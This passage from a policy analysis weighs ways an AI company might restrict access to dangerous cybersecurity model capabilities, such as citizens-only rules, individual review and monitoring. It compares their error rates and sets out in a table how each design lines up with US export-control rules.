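The second row weakens the case for exclusion the most. A state intelligence service can do more harm than most criminals and is better able to recruit an American. A citizens-only rule would therefore probably be least effective against state intelligence services, even though they are the strongest reason to have one. The third row favours exclusion, and it is realistic if nobody can investigate people abroad.

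If H is high enough to justify excluding 7,000 foreigners, the three American misusers who would remain are also a serious problem. The company could instead make its review much stricter for everyone. A review that caught 90% of misusers and wrongly refused 30% of honest applicants would stop 21.6 misusers and refuse about 2,993 honest applicants, doing better than exclusion on both counts. Probably no review is that accurate, given how many spies have passed background investigations. But few researchers need the most dangerous tools, so a company could examine those few closely and monitor them afterwards.

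### Which export-control exclusions each design repeats

The standing export rules don't generally restrict who may use an AI model through an online account. Their rules on cybersecurity code and technology are still a useful comparison, because the government wrote them with security research in mind.

| Design | Repeats | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Exclusion of people in Iran and of Iranian students in the United States | Limits on Americans because they are abroad, for example in China | Green-card holders, refugees, the Brazilian, and Chinese engineers on US work visas |
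| Citizens of listed allies, copied from ITAR | ITAR's attention to every citizenship a person holds | ITAR's condition that the person be a regular employee, if the company also admits freelancers | The Brazilian, and green-card holders from unlisted countries |
| Individual review of foreign ties | Extra suspicion of contacts in China and other restricted countries | Automatic refusal of an Iranian citizen living in Germany | Americans with worrying debts or contacts, and people nobody can check |
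| Proof of work and monitoring | Blocks on places such as Iran | Most distinctions by citizenship among people in countries the company serves | Beginners without a record, and people whose work is secret or pseudonymous |

A company can remove an exclusion from its own rules, but it must still get an export licence for any model or answer that needs one.

The academic in Singapore shows how far a company's rule can differ from export law. The dual-use rules treat her as Singaporean because she is a permanent resident there, so an American firm could normally send her exploit code under the licence exception for cybersecurity items, but ITAR treats her as Chinese. A citizens-only rule or a list of allies would also treat her as Chinese, even for work that the dual-use rules allow.
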